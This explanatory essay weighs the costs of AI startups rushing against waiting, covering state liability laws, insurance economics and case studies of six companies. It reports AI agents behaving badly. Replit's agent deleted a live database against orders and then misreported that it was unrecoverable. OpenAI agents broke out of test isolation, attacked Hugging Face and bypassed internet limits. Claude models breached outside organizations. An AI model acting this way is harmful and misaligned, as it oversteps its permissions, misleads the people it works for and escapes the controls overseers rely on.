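Even if the warning about a backlash is right, it gives a single startup little reason to slow down. A backlash would harm the whole industry, so a company that rushed would bear only a small part of the loss while keeping everything it gained by rushing. This makes the backlash another externality, and it gives AI companies a reason to want rules that bind their careless competitors.

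### What the law asks of small companies

Opponents of strict rules argue that most startups cannot cause a disaster, and that heavy duties would protect large companies from competition. A $300,000 safety engineer would cost the email company a tenth of its annual spending, but would cost Anthropic less than a thousandth of 1% of its revenue for the first nine months of 2026. If every AI company had to hire one, the burden would be far heavier for the startup than for the company whose models could do the most harm.

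American lawmakers have largely accepted this objection. California's SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and reserves most of its duties for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 use the same two thresholds. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York first defined a large developer by its computing, but later adopted California's revenue test and lowered the penalties.

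The European Union's AI Act bases duties on what a model can do and what people use it for, and has no revenue threshold.

| Law | What brings a company under it | Main duties for smaller companies it covers | Added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Training a model above 10^26 calculations | Basic report on each model; incident reports within 15 days | Above $500 million in revenue: safety framework and risk assessments |
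| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | Basic report; incident reports within 72 hours | Above $500 million: framework, registration and regular risk summaries |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | The same | Basic report; incident reports within 72 hours | Above $500 million: framework and yearly outside audit from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Selling or using AI in the EU | Depends on use; many products must tell people they are dealing with AI | Risk management for high-risk uses, and for models presumed dangerous above 10^25 calculations |

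None of the three state laws applies to the email company, because it rents its model. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that a business does not take on a developer's duties just by buying an ordinary AI application. If the email company sells in Europe, it must tell people who deal directly with its assistant that they are using an AI system, which takes one sentence. If it adapted the product to rank job applicants, it would face the much stricter rules for high-risk uses, most of which have not yet taken effect. The EU makes these rules easier on small companies by simplifying the paperwork and lowering the maximum fines.

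Illinois went further than the other two states by requiring audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, prohibits the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and prohibits tying the auditor's pay to the findings. These conditions matter because an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient.

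A revenue threshold spares small companies paperwork, but it is poorly suited to the judgment-proof problem because it exempts the companies with the least to lose in a lawsuit, and so the weakest incentive to be careful. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, raised about $3 billion within a year without selling a product. A company like that could train a model above the computing threshold and still count as small in all three states. In California it would have to publish a basic report on the model, but SB 53 sets its fines only for large developers. Even for them, the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small, since a company earning $500 million a year makes more than that in a day.

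Few companies can afford to train such a model today, so the gap is still narrow. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports projections that the number of models above the threshold will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. California's legislators foresaw part of the problem and wrote in the law (text from AGORA) that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation.

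The objection about small companies applies to the email assistant but not to a small company with a dangerous model. Lawmakers could address both concerns by basing the expensive duties on what a product can do and using revenue only to decide how much paperwork to require.

### What liability and insurance can add

The new state laws do little for victims. SB 53 does not make developers pay for harm their models cause, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. The Illinois bill gave injured people no right to sue under it, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

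Victims can still sue under ordinary law, for example for negligence. A separate bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), proposed to limit these suits. A frontier developer would not be liable for critical harms if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that published both documents but was careless would therefore not be liable, even though carelessness is the main danger of haste.

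Insurance could pay victims more than a startup owns, but a startup has little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, if someone with $30,000 insures against a $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium covers losses they would never have had to bear. The law can require insurance, however. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) considers someone with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, their expected payment is $1,000. With compulsory cover of $500,000, the premium is $5,000, which gives them a stronger reason to avoid the activity unless it is worth the risk. If the insurer bases the premium on the precautions it observes, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves them $500, compared with $100 without insurance.

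Insurance can make things worse if the insurer cannot see the precautions, because someone with full cover no longer loses anything by being careless. An insurer could easily check whether the email assistant asks before it forwards a message, but would struggle to check whether a tired engineer had really read 3,000 test replies. Outside audits and standard tests would therefore make insurance more useful, and they would also inform the public.

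Compulsory insurance can also shut out a startup that ought to go ahead. If hurrying added a 0.4% chance of the $1 billion accident, it would still be slightly better for society than waiting. But a fair premium for that risk would be $4 million, which would leave the email company with two months of runway. Shavell notes that someone whose profits come only later may be unable to pay a premium in advance, and concludes that it may be best to require less than full cover. A startup could ask investors for the premium. If they refused, that would suggest they did not think the gamble was worthwhile once they had to pay for its risk.

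A law could instead require a minimum level of assets, but that would exclude all poor companies, even careful ones. A law could also make a startup's investors or model supplier pay what the startup cannot. Shavell thought this would reduce risk if those parties had money at stake and some control over the company. A frontier developer that supplies the model has both, and could refuse to let a customer's agent move money until the customer had tested the agent. But if venture funds were liable for everything their companies did, they might stop backing harmless ones too.

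Liability is a limited deterrent against the worst disasters, because a company can lose no more than its assets. Tan argues that it can deter even these, because a developer cannot know in advance whether a failure will leave anyone alive to sue. In his model of two companies, the dangerous race ends if a company that releases an unsafe system is liable for twice what the disaster would cost each of them. But no company could pay that much for a global catastrophe, so the judgment-proof problem remains.

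For harm on that scale, Shavell's remaining remedies are criminal penalties, which can deter people who have no money to lose, and direct safety rules. Rules work only as well as regulators know what to require. They also leave too many companies in a dangerous business, because a company that follows them still does not pay for the remaining risk.

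## What happened to companies that hurried and companies that waited

A legal claim against a startup can be worth little once the startup's money is gone. Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 while families and state governments were still pursuing it over harm to children. Its founders had left for Google two years earlier, and its early investors had more than doubled their money.

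Two other companies that hurried, xAI and Replit, fared much better. Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence each held something back. OpenAI both hurried and held something back in 2026, when it had plenty of revenue and could not blame a short runway. For all six, it helps to ask what the company skipped or held back, what it gained, what the downsides were, and who bore them.

### Character.AI

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked on a chatbot at Google that became very popular with its employees, but they left to found Character.AI. Shazeer gave their reasons in *Universally Accessible Intelligence* (Shazeer and Wang, 2023), an interview with a16z, the venture firm that had led the startup's latest funding round. He thought there was "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun", so they founded a startup to "maximally accelerate".

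They also picked a product they could release quickly. Shazeer said that a chatbot doctor would take much longer because its makers would have to be very careful about false information, whereas a chatbot friend was entertainment and could make things up. That was a sensible way to work around language models' known tendency to state falsehoods. But Character.AI let users create the characters, and some characters played doctors. Pennsylvania sued in May 2026, alleging that one chatbot had claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and supplied a fake license number, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Users were already spending an average of two hours a day on the platform in 2023. People who talk to a "friend" for that long may well confide problems that call for a doctor's care, so Character.AI needed some of the safeguards a chatbot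 doctor would have required.

Speed was profitable at first for Character.AI's investors. The company was founded in November 2021 and reached a billion-dollar valuation in March 2023, when it had no revenue (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). In 2024, Google paid $2.7 billion to license its technology and hire the founders and dozens of their colleagues. Investors received $88 a share, about two and a half times the price in the last funding round less than two years earlier, according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*.

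In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide earlier that year after forming a deep attachment to the platform's chatbots. She alleged that Character.AI lacked proper safeguards and had not responded adequately when he mentioned thoughts of self-harm, as Duffy (2026) reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*.

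In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (Garcia, 2025), Garcia told a Senate hearing that Shazeer had publicly spoken of wanting to "build this thing and launch as fast as we can", and she called this reckless disregard for children's safety. The remark shows that the founders put speed first, but it doesn't show what they knew about the danger to a vulnerable teenager. Garcia complained more specifically that Character.AI marketed the app as safe for children of 12 and over. A company should have evidence for such a claim before making it. She also said that the company had kept her from seeing her son's last messages by calling them trade secrets. Another parent, in testimony published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), accused the company of insisting on private arbitration and then refusing to take part.

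In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed Garcia's case to continue. *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (Brittain, 2025) reports that the companies had not convinced her that a chatbot's words were protected speech, and that she refused to rule out Google's liability. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* adds that she treated the app as a product, at least for claims about design defects. Garcia could therefore bring those claims under product liability law.

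No court decided whether her allegations were true, because the defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and four others on undisclosed terms. Google had maintained that Character.AI was a separate company and that Google had no part in designing or managing its models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026). Having a rich co-defendant may have mattered more to the families than any point of law, because Character.AI was losing money.

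By then, Character.AI had changed its product. In October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chats with its characters by November 25 and that it would start checking ages, according to Fortune (2025). SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that this affected about 10% of its 20 million users. If minors had made up the same share in the early days, excluding them would have delayed a company growing 10% a week by little more than a week. They may have been a larger share then, and may have brought in their friends, but even a delay of several weeks would have been minor compared with what followed.

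Computing costs, as well as lawsuits, helped ruin Character.AI. It spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August 2026, or about $7 million a month, while revenue in its best month was $5.3 million, according to Business Today's *Character.AI bankruptcy explained*. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company called its legal costs enormous but conceded that the business was unsustainable even without them. It needed a buyer or another investor and had looked for both. The Russian-language article *Disney наняла сотрудников Character.AI и хочет получить её технологии* (2026) cites court papers in which the company said that lawsuits and regulatory risk had scared them off. Its safety failures therefore hurt it most when it needed outside money.

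Character.ai filed for bankruptcy on October 12, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Disney had already hired 66 of its 86 employees and was expected to pay them $180 million over three years, according to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*. Disney also bid $20 million for a license to the technology. A new company called Smirks and Pangs won the app and the rest of the business for $24.7 million in cash, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Together, the two sales come to less than 5% of investors' 2023 valuation of the company.

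The sale does not include minors' accounts, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). It also excludes the lawsuits, which would stay with the old company. The judge had not approved agreements that would release Disney and the former employees from legal claims. The sales also still needed his approval on December 3, when state attorneys general asked for another week before the hearing, according to *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* (Geoghegan, 2026).

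People with unsettled claims against Character.AI must now share what remains with its other creditors. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports that the company estimated both its assets and its debts at between $50 million and $100 million. Shazeer moved from Google to OpenAI in June 2026, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Hurrying was an excellent decision for those who left in 2024, but it harmed the families most.

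### xAI

Character.AI had raised $193 million before its deal with Google. xAI has raised tens of billions, so its record is a better test of whether having more money stops a company from rushing.

xAI's chatbot, Grok, answers people publicly on the social network X. In May 2025, after someone changed its instructions without permission, Grok brought up violence against white South Africans in unrelated conversations. xAI promised to review such changes and to monitor Grok around the clock. Two months later, another change led Grok to praise Hitler and post antisemitic remarks. xAI apologized and said that for 16 hours, outdated code had made Grok imitate the posts it was answering, including extremist ones.

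A short test would probably have caught Grok's fault. The email company needs 3,000 trials to find a mistake that occurs once in 1,000 messages, but Grok's was much more common. If it had affected only one in 50 replies to hostile posts, 200 trials would have had a 98% chance of revealing it.

The episode did xAI little harm. A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts, and the next day xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. Less than a week later, the US Defense Department awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, as it did for three of xAI's rivals.

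The next failure harmed people more directly. At the end of December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress women, and sometimes children, in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of posts that Grok had produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group was not neutral, since X had once sued it, but governments also thought the problem was serious. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's media regulator, the European Commission and California's attorney general opened investigations. X limited the feature to paying customers, then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothes.

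Few people at xAI had the job of preventing this. The Washington Post reported that its safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025, and CNN reported that three safety staff had left in the weeks before the scandal. On January 6, 2026, during the scandal, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion. Employing a hundred safety engineers at $300,000 each would have cost 0.15% of that per year. xAI could easily have paid for more safety work, although it might have struggled to find experienced people willing to join.

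Investors had probably agreed to the funding before the scandal broke, so it does not show that they were indifferent. SpaceX bought xAI that February at a valuation of $250 billion, but Elon Musk controlled both companies, so the price is weak evidence of what an outsider would have paid. Downloads are better evidence of how the public reacted. The Washington Post, citing the research firm Sensor Tower, reported that daily downloads of the Grok app in the first weeks of January were about 70% higher than a month before. The publicity itself may have caused some of that increase, but the scandal clearly did not drive users away.

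The people in the pictures bore the harm, and many of them had never used Grok. Their best protection has come from lawmakers. A European Union ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without consent takes effect on December 2, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Grok has remained available, and SpaceX released a new version in August 2026.

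### Replit

Replit sells an AI agent that writes and runs software for people who may not know how to program. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was using it to build an application when it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. He had told it repeatedly not to change anything. The agent then reported that the data was unrecoverable, but Lemkin restored it himself.

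Software teams usually keep their test database separate from the one customers rely on, so that a mistake in testing doesn't affect the live data. Replit had skipped this precaution, and its agent could write to the live database. Chief executive Amjad Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and began introducing automatic separation within days. He also promised a mode in which customers could plan changes without letting the agent make them.

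Replit lost very little. In September 2025, it raised $250 million at a valuation of $3 billion and reported that its annualized revenue had grown from $2.8 million to $150 million in less than a year. By March 2026, investors valued it at $9 billion. Lemkin lost some work and was quite frustrated, and other customers got a safer product.

Replit is the best case for early release among the six companies. One customer noticed the failure immediately, reported it publicly, and could undo the damage. But he could undo it only because Replit had done some safety work before launch, building a way to restore an earlier version. That feature would not have helped with a leak.

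Replit started separating the databases within days of the accident, so it could probably have done this earlier without falling far behind competitors. That weakens the excuse for skipping the precaution. But its engineers may not have foreseen how badly the agent would behave, in which case they found out by releasing it early.

### Anthropic's chatbot in 2022

Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but chose not to release it because it wanted more time for safety tests and feared setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, and the race began anyway. Anthropic opened Claude to the public in March 2023.

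Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude put off the rush that followed ChatGPT by a few months at most. If Anthropic had released Claude in August, the rush might have started in the autumn instead of the winter. Nobody can tell whether those months made any later system safer, and the length of the delay depended on when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Amodei later told TIME that he suspected Anthropic had made the right decision, but that it was not clear-cut.

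Anthropic's own loss from waiting is easier to see. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users within about two months and became the chatbot most people know by name. Anthropic gave up the chance to hold that position and had to find its customers elsewhere, mainly among businesses and programmers.

Anthropic's revenue was running at about $1 billion a year at the start of 2025, and the company took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Waiting a few months in 2022 clearly did not prevent that growth, but it is much harder to argue that waiting helped. A reputation for care may have attracted cautious businesses and good researchers, but Claude's skill at programming probably led to more sales, and Claude would have had that skill whichever month it launched.

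Anthropic was also able to wait because it had raised $580 million in the spring of 2022, much of it from the cryptocurrency businessman Sam Bankman-Fried, and had no customers to disappoint. The four-person email company with $4.1 million cannot wait for long.

Anthropic, which waited in 2022, has not always been careful since. In July 2026, it disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organizations during cybersecurity tests that it had set up incorrectly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Those organizations, rather than Anthropic's customers or investors, were the first to be harmed.

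### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They promised to build only a safe AI system more capable than people, and to sell nothing before it was finished. They said this would keep safety work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

Investors gave the company $1 billion that September and about $2 billion more in April 2025, when they valued it at $32 billion. It had around 20 employees. So investors will sometimes fund a company that waits, but these investors were backing Sutskever, one of the best-known researchers in the field. Some of them had probably turned down hundreds of founders who already had a product and customers.

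Sutskever has kept the promise. He declined when Meta tried to buy the company in 2025, although Gross left to work for Meta, and the company still had no product that November. But Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that month that the plan could change, because building such a system might take longer than expected and because he saw value in letting people encounter powerful AI so that they could understand it. He added that even a company that went straight for its goal would have to release the result gradually. He had moved some way toward OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment.

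While it waits, the company learns nothing from customers. It can't discover the kind of failure that Lemkin found at Replit, and it has no revenue to fund it when the $3 billion runs out. Waiting mostly hurts its investors, who chose to accept that.

Outsiders also cannot tell whether waiting has made anything safer. Safe Superintelligence has published almost nothing about its methods, so the promise to delay a product is the only part of its caution that anyone can check. A company without a product could still train a dangerous model, have its weights stolen, or have an accident in its own tests, as OpenAI did.

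### OpenAI in 2026

Lack of money does not seem to explain why AI companies rush. OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year in August 2026, according to The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026), yet it still had some of the most serious accidents any AI developer has reported.

The first was the July attack on Hugging Face. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, investigated it and published its findings in *Brief independent investigation* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents apart during a cybersecurity test, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. The attack ended on July 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI did not establish until July 20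 that its agents were probably responsible, so Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did.

OpenAI then slowed down. According to its own *Path to Astra* (2026), it paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its newest models for release, and held its largest planned training run until August 28. Six days after that run resumed, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed in its highest category of cybersecurity risk. It withheld the model's most advanced cyber abilities from the general public.

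On September 20, an agent in training bypassed the limits on its internet access. OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to different incidents, in which agents had probed American government websites over the summer. A few days later, the press reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

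Hugging Face and the owners of the government websites were harmed first. OpenAI later lost training time and a release, and faced a Senate investigation. It bore a larger share of the harm than xAI or Replit did.

A company with large sales still depends on investors, and still has to reach the next milestone, if it spends faster than it earns. In late September, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least another $30 billion, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Even a well-funded company can't immediately hire more people who know how to contain a capable agent, because there are so few of them. But OpenAI could have tested fewer agents at once, or tested them later, without a larger budget, so lack of resources is a poor explanation for what happened in July.

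Competition is a better explanation. Anthropic released a new model on September 1, and OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later. Because the lead changed hands so often, each company had a strong reason to keep any pause short. The timing may be a coincidence, though, and competition cannot explain why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra while Anthropic was still releasing models.

Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI soon afterwards, blamed the company's culture. The September incident gives his view some support. Ten weeks after the first attack, and after OpenAI had strengthened its controls, an agent again got past a barrier meant to contain it. Habits formed when the product was a chatbot could easily persist after it became an agent. But a second failure would also be likely if the barriers were very hard to build.

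Anthropic had a different culture and a better reputation for safety, but its models also broke into other organizations during tests. Anthropic attributed the breaches to tests that it had configured wrongly, a kind of mistake that a slower second check can catch. Capable agents seem to have made ordinary carelessness much more harmful.

Technical difficulty explains why the barriers failed, but not why OpenAI ran the tests before it had good barriers. A company that knows a problem is hard can wait, so OpenAI must have gone ahead because of competition, habit, or a belief that the risk was small. The public evidence does not show which of these applied. Answering that would require knowing what OpenAI's managers discussed before July, especially whether anyone asked for more time and was refused.

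### The six companies compared

| Company | Skipped or held back | What it gained | What it cost | Who paid most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Skipped safeguards for minors, according to the families | A $1 billion valuation in 16 months; $2.7 billion from Google | Alleged harm to children; lawsuits; no buyer until bankruptcy | Children and their families |
| xAI | Skipped tests of changes to Grok; few safety staff | $20 billion in new funding; more downloads | Millions of sexualized images, by one estimate; investigations | People in the pictures |
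| Replit | Skipped separating test data from live data | Very fast growth; $9 billion valuation | One deleted database, since restored | One customer, briefly |
| Anthropic | Held back a chatbot for several months in 2022 | Time for tests; perhaps a better reputation | The chance to launch before ChatGPT | Its investors and staff |
| Safe Superintelligence | Held back all products, at least until late 2025 | About $3 billion and freedom from customers | No revenue; no lessons from use | Its investors |
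| OpenAI in 2026 | Ran tests without adequate barriers, then paused and shelved a model | Early release of a leading model | Break-ins; lost training time; a lost release | Outside organizations, then OpenAI |

The last column shows the clearest pattern. When these companies waited, most of the harm fell on the people who had chosen to wait, whereas the harm from hurrying fell mostly on others, except at OpenAI, which bore a fair part of it. This matches the theory of externalities, but six companies are far too few to confirm it, and they are not a representative sample.

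All six are famous, and companies become famous by succeeding or by causing a scandal. If a startup spends its last year testing an email assistant, then runs out of cash and closes, it has no users to complain and journalists have nothing to write about. The table includes no such company, although one would be the most important evidence for the view that caution can make a startup fail. Golder and Tellis found the same problem in studies of market pioneers that had left out the failures.

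Leaving out failures can even reverse the result. Suppose ten of 100 hurried startups succeed, and five of 100 careful ones. Newspapers report on all 15 successes and on five hurried startups that failed after a scandal. A reader then knows of 15 hurried startups, ten of which succeeded, and five careful ones, all of which succeeded. Caution looks safer to that reader, even though the careful startups succeeded half as often.

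The mistake can go the other way too. If 1,000 startups hurry and 3% succeed, while 100 are careful and 5% succeed, there will be 30 hurried winners and five careful ones. Someone who studies only the winners will see that most of them were fast and conclude that speed made them succeed, without seeing that most of the losers were fast too.

The labels "hurried" and "waited" are also unreliable. People call a company hasty partly because something went wrong. Thousands of small companies have probably given an agent access to a live database without losing any data, and nobody calls them hasty. Anthropic counts as a company that waited because of one decision in 2022, even though it has released models rapidly since.

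No one can say how much of a company's success or failure came from its speed, because other differences could also have affected the outcome. Character.AI paid more for computing than it earned, Safe Superintelligence had a famous founder, and xAI had Musk's money and a social network on which to advertise. To isolate the effect of speed, a researcher would have to compare companies with similar products, money and founders from the day they were founded, including all those that closed.

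Whether a company's strategy looks successful also depends on when you judge it. In September 2024, moving fast seemed to have worked for Character.AI, because its investors had been paid and no lawsuit had been filed. In January 2023, waiting seemed to have been a mistake for Anthropic, because the public could not use its chatbot and ChatGPT was getting widespread attention. Safe Superintelligence has not yet released anything to judge it by, and the investigations into Grok could still cost its owner far more than they have so far.
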